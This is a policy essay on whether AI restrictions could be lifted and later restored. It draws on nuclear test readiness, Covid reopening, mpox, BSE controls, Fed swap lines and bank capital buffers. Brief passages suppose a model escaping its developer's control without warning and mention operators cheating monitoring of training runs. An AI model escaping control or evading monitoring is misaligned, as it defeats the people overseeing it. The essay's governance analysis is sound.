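In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that drawings and computer programs are not enough to build a nuclear weapon. Designers also need tacit knowledge, the judgement and skill that people learn by working with experienced colleagues and cannot fully put into words. Later nuclear programmes had to partly reinvent the bomb, even when they had information from an earlier one. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if designing and testing stopped for long enough, this knowledge could fade so far that a government that had once built the bomb would have to reinvent it.

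Five years later the United States had a similar problem with Fogbank, a secret material in the W76 submarine warhead. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes what happened. Workers had made Fogbank in the 1980s and kept few records. The plant closed in the 1990s, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left by 2000, when the government decided to refurbish the warhead. Managers saw the risk and planned to build a new plant early, practise at a small pilot plant and look for a substitute material. But the new plant opened a year late, managers moved the pilot plant's money to other programmes, and they dropped the substitute because they were confident that the agency could make Fogbank again, having done so before.

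In March 2007 the final batches of Fogbank turned out to have problems. The first refurbished warhead came a year late, at an extra cost of $69 million. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes a 2009 article from the Los Alamos laboratory saying that staff had reconstructed the process from historical records. Los Alamos eventually traced the trouble to an impurity that Fogbank needed to form properly. The old process had left it in one of the ingredients, but the modern process removed it. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even perfect notes might not have mentioned it.

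The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that GAO documented terrible management but did not show that the necessary expertise was missing. This view has some support, because the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the delay to the whole programme. The government has also said that it solved the problems and that the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old. Lost knowledge can therefore be recovered with enough time and money, but an authority that had to reimpose an AI restriction within weeks would have neither.

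Good records do help to revive lapsed expertise. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that it still uses records from Rocky Flats, a closed factory whose staff made plutonium cores for warheads and documented every process in detail. In 2024 the laboratory produced its first core certified for a new warhead. NNSA, the government's nuclear weapons agency, described this to Congress as restoring a dormant capability.

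AI evaluation probably depends heavily on tacit knowledge. Experienced testers learn which questions bring out an ability that a model did not show at first, and when a model is likely to stop refusing a request. These skills also go out of date quickly. Some of the instruments in the Nevada warehouses might have been usable after five years, but a team that last tested an AI model five years ago would have worked with systems that could barely write a short block of working code.

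### What kept capacity alive

Even supplies that take little skill to store can run down. During the 2009 flu pandemic, the US Strategic National Stockpile handed out about 85 million N95 masks, which filter out airborne particles, and it never replaced most of them. When Covid-19 arrived in early 2020, the stockpile held about 12 million, while health officials estimated that the country might need 3.5 billion in a severe pandemic. The stockpile had a budget of about half a billion dollars a year, but The New York Times found in 2021 that nearly half of it had gone to one company's anthrax vaccines for most of the previous decade. Companies that supply a reserve can lobby to shape it around their products rather than the dangers it is meant to address.

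Judging by these cases, a peacetime job is the best protection. Subcritical experiments continued because weapons scientists needed the data, and the Department of Energy called the benefit to test readiness secondary. But everyday work preserves only the skills that it happens to use. Much of the equipment that only a nuclear test requires sat in storage with minimal maintenance, and in 2011 nobody was assigned to 59 of the 411 important posts across all the organisations involved. Exercises like Unicorn can cover some of the rest. An AI reserve could divide the work in a similar way:

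| Part of the reserve | Possible everyday use | What needs a drill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power to block or recall a model | Reviewing new releases | Issuing an order and defending it in court within days |
| Register of chips and data centres | Catching smugglers | Finding chips that their owners have hidden |
| Monitoring devices | Checking where exported chips are | Detecting banned training when the operator is trying to cheat |
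| Resident inspectors | Checking security and incident reports | Confirming that a training run has stopped |
| Evaluation teams | Testing models before release | Judging within days whether a model already in use is dangerous |

Amodei's proposal would keep the agency's staff in practice, even if they blocked only one release in ten years, because they would see test results for every large model. A law that merely let the president create such an agency in an emergency would cost less, but the new agency would have to hire people with no experience of the job.

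Budgets need protection too, since money for something that may never happen is easy to cut. Scheber (2025) proposes holding funds for nuclear test preparations in an escrow account until the government needs them. That would let preparations start sooner, but it would not keep anyone in practice. A steady levy on AI developers would suit evaluators better. Anthropic suggests something close to this, a common industry fund that would pay evaluators without making them depend on any single company. Standby can also be expensive. During the Fogbank delay, the plant that assembles warheads spent $24 million in one year on staying ready, partly to maintain its technicians' skills, while the whole nuclear test readiness programme needed $17.5 million.

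Another option is to make the measure permanent, as central banks did with their emergency currency lines. The lines then did not have to be revived, but they were also no longer an emergency measure.

### The danger of abuse

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks how civilisation could survive a technology that lets a small group destroy it. One possibility is surveillance thorough enough to catch anyone who tries. He sees reasons to develop the capacity beforehand, since there may be no time once the technology exists. But he warns that building it risks "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a future dictator only has to switch the system on to use it for repression, even if its builders never meant to use it.

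Bostrom has in mind surveillance of whole populations, whereas inspectors of AI training would, for now, need to watch only some large buildings and a few companies. That difference shrinks as algorithms improve and inspectors have to watch ever smaller groups of chips. A government could abuse even today's proposals. If chips must prove their location to work, whoever controls the checking system might be able to switch off a newspaper's computers, or another country's. A device that inspects what a chip is doing might also reveal what people ask their AI systems. Amodei, who wants the government to have the blocking power, warns in the same essay that AI could infer the innermost details of every citizen's life. He doubts that anyone can safely entrust the technology entirely to governments or to companies.

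One reply is to split control, so that no single person or office can use the system. Bostrom suggests designs in which several independent parties must agree before it operates and each official sees only the information the task requires. In Anthropic's legal version, the agency has to sue and a court decides. If catastrophe were imminent, the agency could act first, but its order would lapse after a set period unless the court upheld it. Splitting control would prevent many abuses by a single official or agency. It offers less protection if one party controls all the institutions, and secrecy can weaken it even when they are independent. For example, a special court had approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records for years before Snowden's disclosures.

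Narrow triggers are meant to stop a power from being used for new purposes. Amodei would confine the blocking power to the four listed risks, with protection against political favouritism. Under one option that Anthropic lists, the agency could act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an outside evaluator's finding of serious danger, and not on its own assessment of the risk. The effect of a narrow trigger depends largely on how officials interpret its wording. The law behind the phone-records programme covered only records "relevant" to an investigation, and the government persuaded the court that nearly everyone's records were relevant. Narrow triggers can also exclude a danger that nobody foresaw. Amodei admits that some of the largest risks were missing from Anthropic's earlier lists of safety requirements.

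Public logs would record each use of the system, who approved it and why. They would make hidden abuse harder and help show whether the reserve works. But an agency can keep entries secret on security grounds, and outside overseers learn only what it lets them see. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports a current example from the Nevada nuclear site. The chair of a federal safety board told Congress that officials had denied the board unredacted reports, operational databases and schedules of highly hazardous activities.

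All three replies rely on people continuing to follow the rules, so limiting what the equipment can do is a stronger safeguard. A device that reports only whether a chip is training a large model cannot reveal anyone's conversations, and a future government that wanted more would have to replace the hardware, which takes time and is hard to hide. Registers and evaluation teams also carry fairly little risk of repression, so there is a good case for keeping them permanently and using them every day. The case is much weaker for a remote off switch or for devices that read what chips process. A government could develop and test those at a few volunteer sites without installing them everywhere, though it would then need longer to bring back any restriction that depends on them.

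## Whether lifting in steps gives warning in time, judged by public health

Reserve powers are useful only if officials learn in time that they need them. Advocates of lifting restrictions in steps expect each step to provide that warning, and public health has the richest record on whether it does. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a rise in infections showed up in hospital figures within a few weeks, which was usually early enough, but governments often failed to act on the warning. With mad cow disease, the effect of a rule change took about five years to appear, and regulators loosened the rules over more than fifteen years. Some AI harms may be just as slow to appear, and others may be so sudden that no waiting period would help.

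### The reopening guidance of April 2020

By mid-April 2020 about half the world had been under some form of lockdown, as Lacina (2020) reported from a briefing by the World Health Organization (WHO). Within a day of each other, WHO and the European Commission then published advice on reopening.

WHO set six conditions for ending a lockdown, according to NPR's *WHO sets 6 conditions for ending a coronavirus lockdown* (2020). A country should have transmission under control and be able to find, test, isolate and treat every case and trace the contacts. It should also have reduced the risk in places such as nursing homes, introduced precautions in schools and workplaces, prepared for imported cases and won the public's cooperation. eucrim's *Roadmap to Lift Corona Containment Measures* summarises the European Commission's three criteria as the state of the epidemic, the capacity of the health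 system and the capacity to monitor the disease.

Most of these conditions concern a country's ability to notice and handle a new outbreak, rather than the current level of danger. An AI regulator could do the same by refusing to raise a compute cap until inspectors can monitor activity above the old one.

The European Commission and the WHO both expected some steps to go wrong. The Commission's *European roadmap shows path towards common lifting of containment measures* told governments to prepare for a return to stricter rules, and a WHO annex on schools, *Considerations for school-related public health measures in the context of COVID-19* (2020), explained "adjust" as "loosen or reinstate".

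WHO and the European Commission disagreed about how long to wait between steps. WHO's *COVID-19 Strategy Update* (2020) suggested at least two weeks, the upper end of the usual time between infection and symptoms. The Commission's *Joint European Roadmap towards lifting COVID-19 containment measures* (2020) gave one month as an example. Two weeks was probably too short, since patients often took another week or more to reach hospital and officials then had to collect the figures. The two recommendations differed by about a factor of two even though doctors had already studied thousands of cases.

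### England's first exit, summer 2020

England eased its first lockdown in steps, but left too little time between them. In April 2020, ministers set five tests for starting to ease the lockdown, including a sustained fall in deaths. The Institute for Government's *Lifting lockdown* argued that these tests were a poor guide to the longer term and called for new ones that explained how ministers would balance health against the economy. In May, the UK Government's *Our plan to rebuild* (2020) divided the reopening into three steps, each with an earliest start date.

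The largest step came on 4 July, when pubs, restaurants, hotels and hairdressers reopened. Ministers allowed more activities on 11, 13 and 25 July, and in August they subsidised restaurant meals. The four July relaxations came within three weeks, so nobody could have told from hospital figures which of them had raised infections, or whether the first was safe before the last took effect.

Ministers were confident because hospital numbers had fallen. The UK Government's *The next chapter in our plan to rebuild* (2020) stated that "the virus is in retreat" and noted that fewer than 2,000 Covid patients were in hospital, compared with 20,219 on 12 April. But most of those patients had caught the virus weeks earlier, under tighter rules, so the low figure was good evidence that the lockdown had worked but little help in predicting what would happen without it.

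The warning came by early September. Reported cases in the UK had risen from about 600 a day in early July to almost 3,000 on 6 September, and although wider testing explained some of the increase, hospital admissions were rising too. On 21 September the government's scientific advisory group, SAGE, recommended a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. A week earlier, Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had banned gatherings of more than six people. He now added only weaker measures, such as an earlier closing time for pubs and, in October, a system of local tiers. England's second lockdown began on 5 November, 45 days after SAGE's advice, which is long enough for infections that double every two weeks to grow more than eightfold.

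Johnson had said in July that he saw a second national lockdown as being like a nuclear deterrent, which he would keep but certainly did not want to use. People who have just lifted an unpopular restriction often share that attitude, which makes the step harder to reverse in practice than it looks in the plan. An AI regulator who has told companies and investors that the worst is over will probably feel the same reluctance to bring restrictions back.

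### England's second exit, spring 2021

After another lockdown in January 2021, the government published a more careful plan. The UK Government's *COVID-19 Response* (2021) set out four steps, each with a date before which it would not happen:

| Step | Earliest date | Actual date | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 March | 8 March | Schools reopen; small outdoor gatherings from 29 March |
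| 2 | 12 April | 12 April | Shops, hairdressers and outdoor service in pubs |
| 3 | 17 May | 17 May | Indoor service in pubs and restaurants; small gatherings indoors |
| 4 | 21 June | 19 July | End of nearly all legal limits on social contact |

Before each step, ministers applied four tests. The vaccination programme had to be going well, and vaccines had to be reducing hospital admissions and deaths. Infection rates must not threaten to overwhelm hospitals, and new variants of the virus must not have fundamentally changed the risks.

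The government set the steps five weeks apart, allowing four weeks for the effects of a step to show in the data and one week to give businesses and the public notice of the next. The reasoning is the same as in the invented schedule for a compute cap, except that the government could base its four weeks on a year of observations.

The test about variants soon became relevant when Public Health England, the national health agency, classed the more transmissible Delta variant as a concern on 7 May. Ministers went ahead with the third step ten days later, but on 14 June they postponed the fourth by four weeks. By 10 July, health workers had given another 7 million vaccine doses, according to the UK Government's plan for the final step. The pause was useful because vaccination progressed during it. A pause between two increases in a compute cap would similarly be more useful if developers and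 testers had specific work to finish in that time.

Even with daily data and three earlier steps to learn from, officials could not reliably predict the effect of the fourth. Before it, the health secretary, Sajid Javid, warned that cases could reach 100,000 a day. Reported cases instead fell by roughly 40% in the two weeks after the step took effect on 19 July, and scientists disagreed about why.

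Comparing the two exits does not isolate the effect of longer intervals, because the first took place without vaccines. Public Health England estimated that vaccination had prevented 46,300 hospital admissions by 25 June 2021, according to a government paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). The second exit also never tested reversal. *The Four Steps of the Lockdown Roadmap Explained* (2021), published by the governing Conservative Party, called the plan "a one-way road to freedom", and ministers kept the third step in place when Delta spread.

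The government did reverse course that winter, after the arrival of Omicron, a variant that spread faster still. In September 2021 it had published a "Plan B" of mask rules, working from home and vaccine passes. On 8 December, eleven days after confirming the first British cases, it announced that it was using the plan. This took days rather than weeks partly because the plan had been prepared in advance. It also helped that Plan B was far milder than a lockdown and so easier to impose.

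### What the Covid inquiry concluded

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, reported on these decisions on 20 November 2025. According to its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, none of the UK's four governments had a strategy for leaving the first lockdown when they entered it. The inquiry found that England lifted most restrictions on 4 July 2020 despite advice that this was high-risk. It also found that a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October could have shortened the November lockdown or possibly avoided it.

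In 2021, all four UK governments delayed relaxations because of Delta. Hallett, in the inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, said they had planned this exit from lockdown more effectively, though vaccines had made the task "considerably easier". She was much more critical of their planning for the following winter. Advisers had repeatedly named a variant that could escape immunity as the biggest strategic risk, yet governments had no detailed contingency plans for one. More than 30,000 people in the UK died with Covid-19 between November 2021 and June 2022, and Hallett thought the result would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants.

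Comparing the four UK nations gives a rough check on how much the pace of easing mattered. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland reopened more slowly than England in summer 2020. Scotland then imposed strict local measures quickly when outbreaks appeared, and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. Wales received clear advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but did not begin its two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. Wales had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four nations from August to December. The inquiry blames this partly on late and failed restrictions and partly on relaxing too quickly.

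In Northern Ireland, ministers extended their circuit breaker restrictions by a week, let them lapse for a week and then brought them back for two. Cases rose by 25% around the lapse. Hallett calls this a correlation, and one week is a short time for new infections to appear as confirmed cases, so the lapse may not explain the whole rise.

Judging by these four cases, a slow reopening helped less than a quick response to the first bad figures. The cases were not independent, however. BBC's *Lockdown could have been avoided* reports that free travel from England, where many restrictions had already ended, hurt the more cautious exits. A country that keeps a stricter AI cap than its neighbours would have a similar problem if its citizens could use the neighbours' models over the internet.

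### A tested alert system: Austin, Texas

Johnson could more easily put off decisions in autumn 2020 because nobody had set in advance the infection level that would bring restrictions back. Austin had set such a level in May 2020. Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021), in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, describe how they chose the thresholds for the Austin metropolitan area, which has about 2.2 million people.

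Yang and colleagues chose new hospital admissions for Covid-19, averaged over seven days, as their indicator. They decided against confirmed cases, which depended heavily on how many people Austin could test. Deaths were more reliable but came too late, since a fatal illness took about three weeks on average. The number of patients in hospital varied with how long each one stayed. Few places published figures for new admissions, so the city had to arrange to collect them.

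The system had four stages. Yang and colleagues estimated how many people each infected person would go on to infect under each stage, if nobody were immune:

| Stage | Example measures | People infected by each case | Admissions per day (seven-day average) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue | Masks and distancing recommended | 2.29 | Below 10 |
| Yellow | Mask rules, partial limits on restaurants and bars | 1.87 | 10 to 20 |
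| Orange | No indoor dining, no medium or large gatherings | 1.45 | 20 to 120 |
| Red | Order to stay at home | 1.02 | Above 120 |

The model used the same thresholds for tightening and loosening. The city would enter the red stage when average admissions rose above 120 and could leave when they fell back below that number. A two-threshold rule would require a fall to some lower number first. To prevent rapid switching, the model instead kept every stage in force for at least 14 days. A minimum stay is simpler to explain than a second threshold, but it delays tightening if the epidemic worsens just after a change.

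To find the thresholds, Yang and colleagues built a simulation in which people move from susceptible to exposed, infectious and recovered, with separate groups by age and health risk. They fitted it to Austin's hospital records and ran it forward from October 2020 to September 2021, with random variation in each run. Every day in a stage carried a penalty, which was larger for stricter stages. If *c*ₜ is the penalty on day *t*, the task was to choose thresholds that made the expected sum *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*_T as small as possible, on condition that

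P(peak number of intensive care patients ≤ 331) ≥ 0.95,

where 331 was the number of intensive care beds available for Covid patients. The condition expresses what the city refused to risk, and the penalties express what it was trying to save. Somebody still has to decide how much worse a day in red is than a day in orange, and no simulation can settle that.

Yang and colleagues then compared their rule with four others, using 300 simulated years for each:

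| Rule | What triggers the strictest stage | Median days in that stage | Chance of running out of intensive care beds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimised, four stages | 120 admissions a day | 14 | 2.7% |
| Optimised, two stages only | 90 admissions a day | 65 | 1.7% |
| Optimised for all hospital beds | 200 admissions a day | 0 | 20% |
| Based on France's system | Covid patients in 60% of intensive care beds | 39 | 38% |
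| Based on Harvard's reopening criteria | 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% |

The comparison with the two-stage rule is good evidence for graded restrictions. Without the orange stage, the city would have had to lock down sooner, and for 65 days instead of 14, to be about as safe. This overstates the benefit, because the four-stage rule kept Austin in orange for much of the winter. On 1 January 2021, 85% of the simulated cities were in orange and the rest in red.

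The French rule did badly on both counts. By the time Covid patients fill 60% of the intensive care beds, many of the people who will need the remaining beds have already caught the virus. A lockdown that starts this late has to last longer, and intensive care still overflows in more than a third of the runs. A slow indicator can therefore reduce both safety and freedom.

These results come from a simulation that its designers also used to choose their own rule's thresholds, which favours that rule over ones designed for other places. The simulation also assumes that the public complies. The University of Texas at Austin's *System Linked to Operational Hospitals, Shorter Lockdowns, Lives Saved* credits the system with helping to prevent hospital surges and long lockdowns in practice, but the university led the research, and nobody can know what would have happened that year without the system.

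A threshold is also of limited use if a higher authority can overrule the response, as happened in Austin. When the city and the surrounding county restricted late-night indoor dining over the New Year holiday because hospital admissions were climbing, the Texas Supreme Court blocked the orders.

### Mpox: an emergency that came back

WHO declared mpox, a viral disease formerly called monkeypox, an international emergency in July 2022, after it had spread to dozens of countries that rarely saw it. Such a declaration allows WHO's director-general to issue temporary recommendations to governments, but does not itself restrict anything. The recommendations lapse after three months unless renewed. WHO ended the emergency on 11 May 2023, when reported cases had fallen by almost 90% in three months.

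That worldwide figure mostly reflected the outbreak in Europe and the Americas. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had a long-standing epidemic of a different type of the virus, with little testing and no vaccination campaign. Around September 2023, a new variant began to spread from person to person in the east of the country. By August 2024, the country had reported more than 15,600 cases and 537 deaths that year. On 14 August, WHO declared a second emergency, which lasted until 5 September 2025.

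Ending the first emergency was reasonable for the outbreak that had caused it, but it would have been a mistake to treat a falling global total as evidence that every form of the disease was declining. AI regulators could make a similar mistake if they lifted a restriction because total incidents had fallen, even though one kind of attack was growing in countries that report few incidents.

WHO had kept some protection in place by issuing longer-lasting recommendations in August 2023, which asked countries to continue surveillance and prepare for new outbreaks. Declaring the emergency again then took one committee meeting. But the Congolese vaccination campaign did not start until 5 October 2024, 52 days after the declaration, even though wealthier countries had been using the vaccine since 2022.

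### Mad cow disease: steps measured in years

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease of cattle that spread through feed containing the remains of infected animals. People can catch a related disease from infected beef, and nearly 180 have died of it in the UK.

A cow infected with BSE typically takes about five years to show symptoms. Britain banned the feed that spread the disease in July 1988, but the number of sick cattle kept rising until 1992, when it passed 36,000. Some farmers went on using the old feed, but most of the delay came from animals infected before the ban. Anyone who judged the ban after two years would have thought it useless. If Britain had recklessly relaxed the ban, the harm would also have taken years to show.

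The European Union therefore went looking for the disease instead of waiting for cattle to fall ill. From 2001, laboratories tested the brains of all healthy cattle over 30 months old that were slaughtered for food, as well as animals that had died or shown suspicious signs. In most of the following years they tested around ten million animals. They found more than 2,100 cases in 2001 and only 67 in 2009. The European Commission published a roadmap for relaxing the controls in 2005 and a second in 2010, and the main changes came slowly:

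| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| May 2006 | End of the ten-year ban on exports of British beef |
| January 2009 | Most older member states may test healthy cattle only from 48 months |
| July 2011 | Most member states may raise that age to 72 months |
| 2013 | Most member states may stop testing healthy cattle; pig and poultry protein returns to fish feed |
| September 2021 | Pig protein returns to poultry feed, and poultry protein to pig feed |

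Regulators never lifted the ban on feeding cattle protein to cattle, the practice that had caused the BSE epidemic. They could check separately whether this core measure was working, because if it was, cattle born after the 2001 feed ban should almost never have had the disease.

Surveillance continued throughout, but the table shows that the largest relaxations reduced it, which makes a return of the disease harder to spot. The Commission partly made up for this by continuing to test the animals most likely to be infected, such as those that died on farms. Those tests still caught isolated cases in Ireland in 2015, France in 2016 and Scotland in 2018, and no new epidemic followed.

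### What carries over to AI

Austin's method suits AI harms that are frequent and quick to appear, such as fraud or simple cyberattacks. A regulator would need an indicator comparable to hospital admissions. Public counts of AI incidents are more like confirmed cases, since they depend on how hard people look and what companies disclose. Large-scale damage, like deaths in an epidemic, appears too late to serve as a warning. A measure between these two might work, such as the weekly number of serious attacks that use a particular model. Companies hold most of the records, so a restriction's drafters would have to require access to them before the first step.

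Frequent rule changes should also be easier to follow with AI than they were with Covid. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, counts 582 sets of Covid regulations for England up to March 2022, and the inquiry found that people struggled to tell which rules applied to them. A compute cap would apply to a few companies with large legal departments.

Setting the thresholds would be much harder. Epidemiologists know roughly how infections grow, so Yang and colleagues could test a rule on 300 simulated years before anyone relied on it. Nobody has a comparable model of how harm depends on an AI system's compute or abilities. Yang and colleagues complain that many Covid alert systems rested on expert opinion rather than careful analysis of the trade-offs, and for now an AI alert system would have to rely on expert opinion too.

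Each rise in a compute cap brings new models, which is a little like deliberately releasing a new variant of a virus. Under the English roadmap, a new variant was a reason to reassess everything, so an AI regulator would have to reassess everything at every step.

Lifting restrictions in steps and watching for problems does not work for sudden harms. A Covid wave begins with a few cases, and even a late lockdown can shrink it. But a model that escapes its developer's control might cause no small incidents first, and restoring the cap would not bring it back under control. For such dangers, the evidence has to come from tests before the step, and the waiting period afterwards adds little.

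Slow and hidden harms are closer to BSE. The active search carries over well, because inspectors could look for concealed flaws in software written by AI systems without waiting for someone to exploit them. The long intervals carry over poorly, because algorithms improve every year, whereas cattle disease did not become more dangerous while regulators waited. At the low end of Barnett's estimates, better algorithms would loosen an unchanged cap by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, over five years. A regulator who waited that long would have to keep lowering the cap to hold the danger steady.

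## Whether a lifted measure can be put back, judged by finance and sanctions

Financial authorities have several times ended an emergency measure and then wanted it back, and how fast they could restore it depended mainly on who had to agree. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, restored its dollar loans to foreign central banks over a weekend in 2010, whereas the US Treasury needed an act of Congress before it could repeat a guarantee from 2008. Those measures helped the institutions they applied to. The UN sanctions on Iran are a closer match because they burden their target, as AI restrictions would. They came back on schedule in September 2025 over Russian and Chinese objections, but a year later the UN still had no experts monitoring them.

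### The dollar swap lines

Many banks outside the United States borrow and lend in dollars, which their own central banks cannot create. If other lenders become afraid to lend to them, these banks may be unable to borrow dollars at a reasonable price. A swap line lets their central bank get dollars from the Fed. Suppose a euro costs $1.30. The European Central Bank (ECB) might give the Fed €100 million for $130 million and lend the dollars to banks in its region. The ECB bears the loss if one of them defaults. On an agreed date, up to about three months later, the two central banks swap the same sums back, and the ECB pays the Fed interest.

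The Fed opened the first swap lines in December 2007 and had fourteen by the end of October 2008. They expired on 1 February 2010, when markets were calm and banks had nearly stopped using them. By late April, the Greek government was in serious trouble and worry about Europe's public finances was spreading to its banks. On the evening of Sunday 9 May, 97 days after the old lines expired, the Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2010) announced new ones with the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Canada and Switzerland, citing "the reemergence of strains" in Europe's dollar markets. Japan's central bank joined the next day.

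European banks needed the dollars. *Swap Lines*, a case study by Yale's New Bagehot Project, counts 34 operations in which the ECB and its national partners lent dollars to banks between May 2010 and February 2011. The new lines were also temporary and were due to end in January 2011, but the central banks extended them four times. In December 2012, the Federal Reserve (2012) announced the last extension, to February 2014. Three months before that date, the six central banks turned the lines into standing arrangements that would last "until further notice" (Federal Reserve 2013).

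Restoring the lines was easy for reasons that would not all apply to AI. The Fed's monetary policy committee could authorise them without asking Congress. The contracts, accounts and staff from the first round were still in place. Above all, the other central banks wanted the lines back.

The nine central banks that the Fed left out in May 2010, including those of Australia, Brazil and South Korea, went without swap lines for ten years. When Covid-19 unsettled markets in March 2020, the Fed reopened lines with all nine in a single day. The long gap seems not to have harmed the Fed's ability to act, probably because its staff had kept the standing lines going in the meantime. Everyday use had protected nuclear testing skills in much the same way.

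### Loans that lose their users

A permanent swap line would be a bad idea if banks relied on it all the time. The Fed discourages that by making the dollars expensive. In 2010, they cost one percentage point more than the overnight rate that markets expected, which is more than a sound bank pays in normal conditions.

Suppose the overnight rate is 1%, so that the emergency rate is 2%, and a bank needs $1 billion for three months. In a panic, private lenders might charge 4%. The bank would pay them $10 million in interest, or $5 million through its central bank, so it takes the emergency loan. Once the panic passes and private lenders charge 1.3%, the same loan costs $3.25 million from them and still $5 million through the central bank. The bank then switches to private lenders without being told to, and it would switch back if the panic returned.

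This is roughly what happened after 2008. Outstanding borrowing on the Fed's lines fell from about $554 billion at the end of 2008 to about $10 billion a year later, so hardly anyone was affected when the lines expired a month later. Officials did not have to judge which banks still needed help, because each bank knew what it could borrow elsewhere. But low use at the end of 2009 was no guide to whether banks would need the lines in May 2010.

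Pricing also makes a standing line easy to keep open, since almost nobody uses it in calm times. An AI rule could work similarly if it stayed on the books permanently but applied only to models that failed a safety test. Copying the price mechanism would be harder. A regulator could charge a fee for training above a compute cap, or require insurance whose premium falls as insurers become convinced that the models are safe. But a bank drops an emergency loan because it no longer needs one, while a developer that expects a new model to earn billions might pay almost any fee, whatever the danger. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base a premium.

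### Doors that legislators closed

The Fed could bring its swap lines back because no one had forbidden it to do so. Other rescuers had less freedom. In September 2008, a money market fund that held debt from the failed bank Lehman Brothers could no longer pay investors the full dollar per share they expected. Money market funds hold short-term debt, and savers treat them much like bank accounts, so investors in similar funds rushed to withdraw. On 19 September, the Treasury announced that it would guarantee investors' holdings in funds that paid a fee. According to the New Bagehot Project's *Account Guarantee Programs*, the Exchange Stabilization Fund, a $50 billion pool that the Treasury controlled, backed the guarantee.

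The guarantee worked, and the run subsided. The Treasury closed the programme a year later without having paid a claim. But on 3 October 2008, two weeks after the announcement, Congress prohibited the Treasury from using that pool for "any future guaranty programs" for money market funds, in the words of the U.S. Code. A serious argument for the ban was that investors who expect a rescue will put money into riskier funds. But Congress banned the tool's reuse while the first guarantee was still running, and provided no replacement.

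In March 2020, investors rushed to withdraw money from the funds again. On 18 March the Fed announced a programme of loans to banks that bought assets from the funds, and withdrawals were already slowing when Congress suspended its ban on Treasury guarantees on 27 March. The suspension lasted only until the end of the year, and any new guarantee could cover no more than what each investor held on the day before it was announced. The Treasury never used its restored power. The ban therefore did little damage, but only because the Fed had a tool that Congress had left in place.

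The second case in which a return was blocked dates from December 2020. Congress had given the Treasury money that spring to absorb losses on the Fed's pandemic lending, and the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, declined to extend the programmes beyond the end of the year. Senate Republicans wanted to prevent the next administration from restarting them. Pat Toomey, a senator from Pennsylvania, drafted the provisions and negotiated the final text with Mnuchin and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, according to his remarks in the Congressional Record (2020).

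The law took back $429 billion. Mayer Brown's *$900 Billion Stimulus Package Signed Into Law* (2020) explains that the law also barred the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund to back any Fed programme that was "the same" as one that had used the spring money, except one that supported consumer and small-business loans. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve’s Response to COVID-19* reports that, in practice, the Fed could not reopen its programmes for corporate bonds, city and state debt, or loans to mid-sized businesses.

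An earlier draft would have banned "similar" programmes as well. Changing that word left the Fed free to design a somewhat different programme in a later crisis, though lawyers might then spend valuable days arguing about how different it had to be.

Once a legislature has lifted an unpopular compute cap, AI companies might persuade it to pass a ban of this kind, forbidding the regulator from imposing "the same" cap again, perhaps as a late addition to a budget bill. Both American bans came from legislators who disliked what the executive had just done in an emergency, and many legislators would dislike a training cap at least as much. A regulator that wants to keep its power to reinstate a cap has to win the argument for that power while it is lifting the cap, when its opponents are strongest and the danger seems to have passed.

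### A burden that banks have to take back

Swap lines and guarantees are forms of support, so their recipients welcome their return. Companies will resist the return of AI restrictions because the restrictions bind them. At least one financial measure, the countercyclical capital buffer, is more like an AI restriction in this respect.

A bank has to fund part of its lending with capital, meaning shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Since the 2008 crisis, regulators have been able to require extra capital in good times and release it in bad ones. In Britain, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee sets the extra amount as a percentage of a bank's UK lending, with riskier loans counting for more. At a rate of 1%, a bank with £200 billion of UK lending, weighted for risk, must hold an extra £2 billion of capital. If the committee cuts the rate to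 zero, the bank can use that £2 billion the same day to cover losses or support new loans. The committee usually gives a year's notice before raising the rate again, because banks need time to rebuild the capital out of profits.

The committee's decisions from 2016 to 2023 were these:

| Decision | New rate | Start date set | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2016 | 0.5% | 29 March 2017 | Cancelled before it started |
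| July 2016 | 0% | At once | Followed the Brexit referendum |
| June 2017 | 0.5% | 27 June 2018 | Took effect |
| November 2017 | 1% | 28 November 2018 | Took effect |
| December 2019 | 2% | 16 December 2020 | Cancelled before it started |
| March 2020 | 0% | At once | Followed the outbreak of Covid-19 |
| December 2021 | 1% | 13 December 2022 | Took effect |
| July 2022 | 2% | 5 July 2023 | Took effect |

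The committee removed the 1% rate in a day in March 2020, and it took 33 months to return. Both cuts were immediate, but two of the six increases never took effect because a new shock arrived during the year of notice. The committee was right to cancel them, since the buffer is meant to shrink in a crisis. But a long notice period also gives a reinstatement many chances to fail. If companies had a year's notice of a new AI cap, they could spend it lobbying against the cap, or start every large training run they could afford before the deadline.

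An AI regulator would therefore want to reverse these timings, stopping new training runs immediately and giving notice before loosening any restrictions. Notice still makes sense for requirements that take time to meet, such as moving model weights to a more secure data centre. The regulator could ban runs above the old cap immediately and give companies six months to move the weights.

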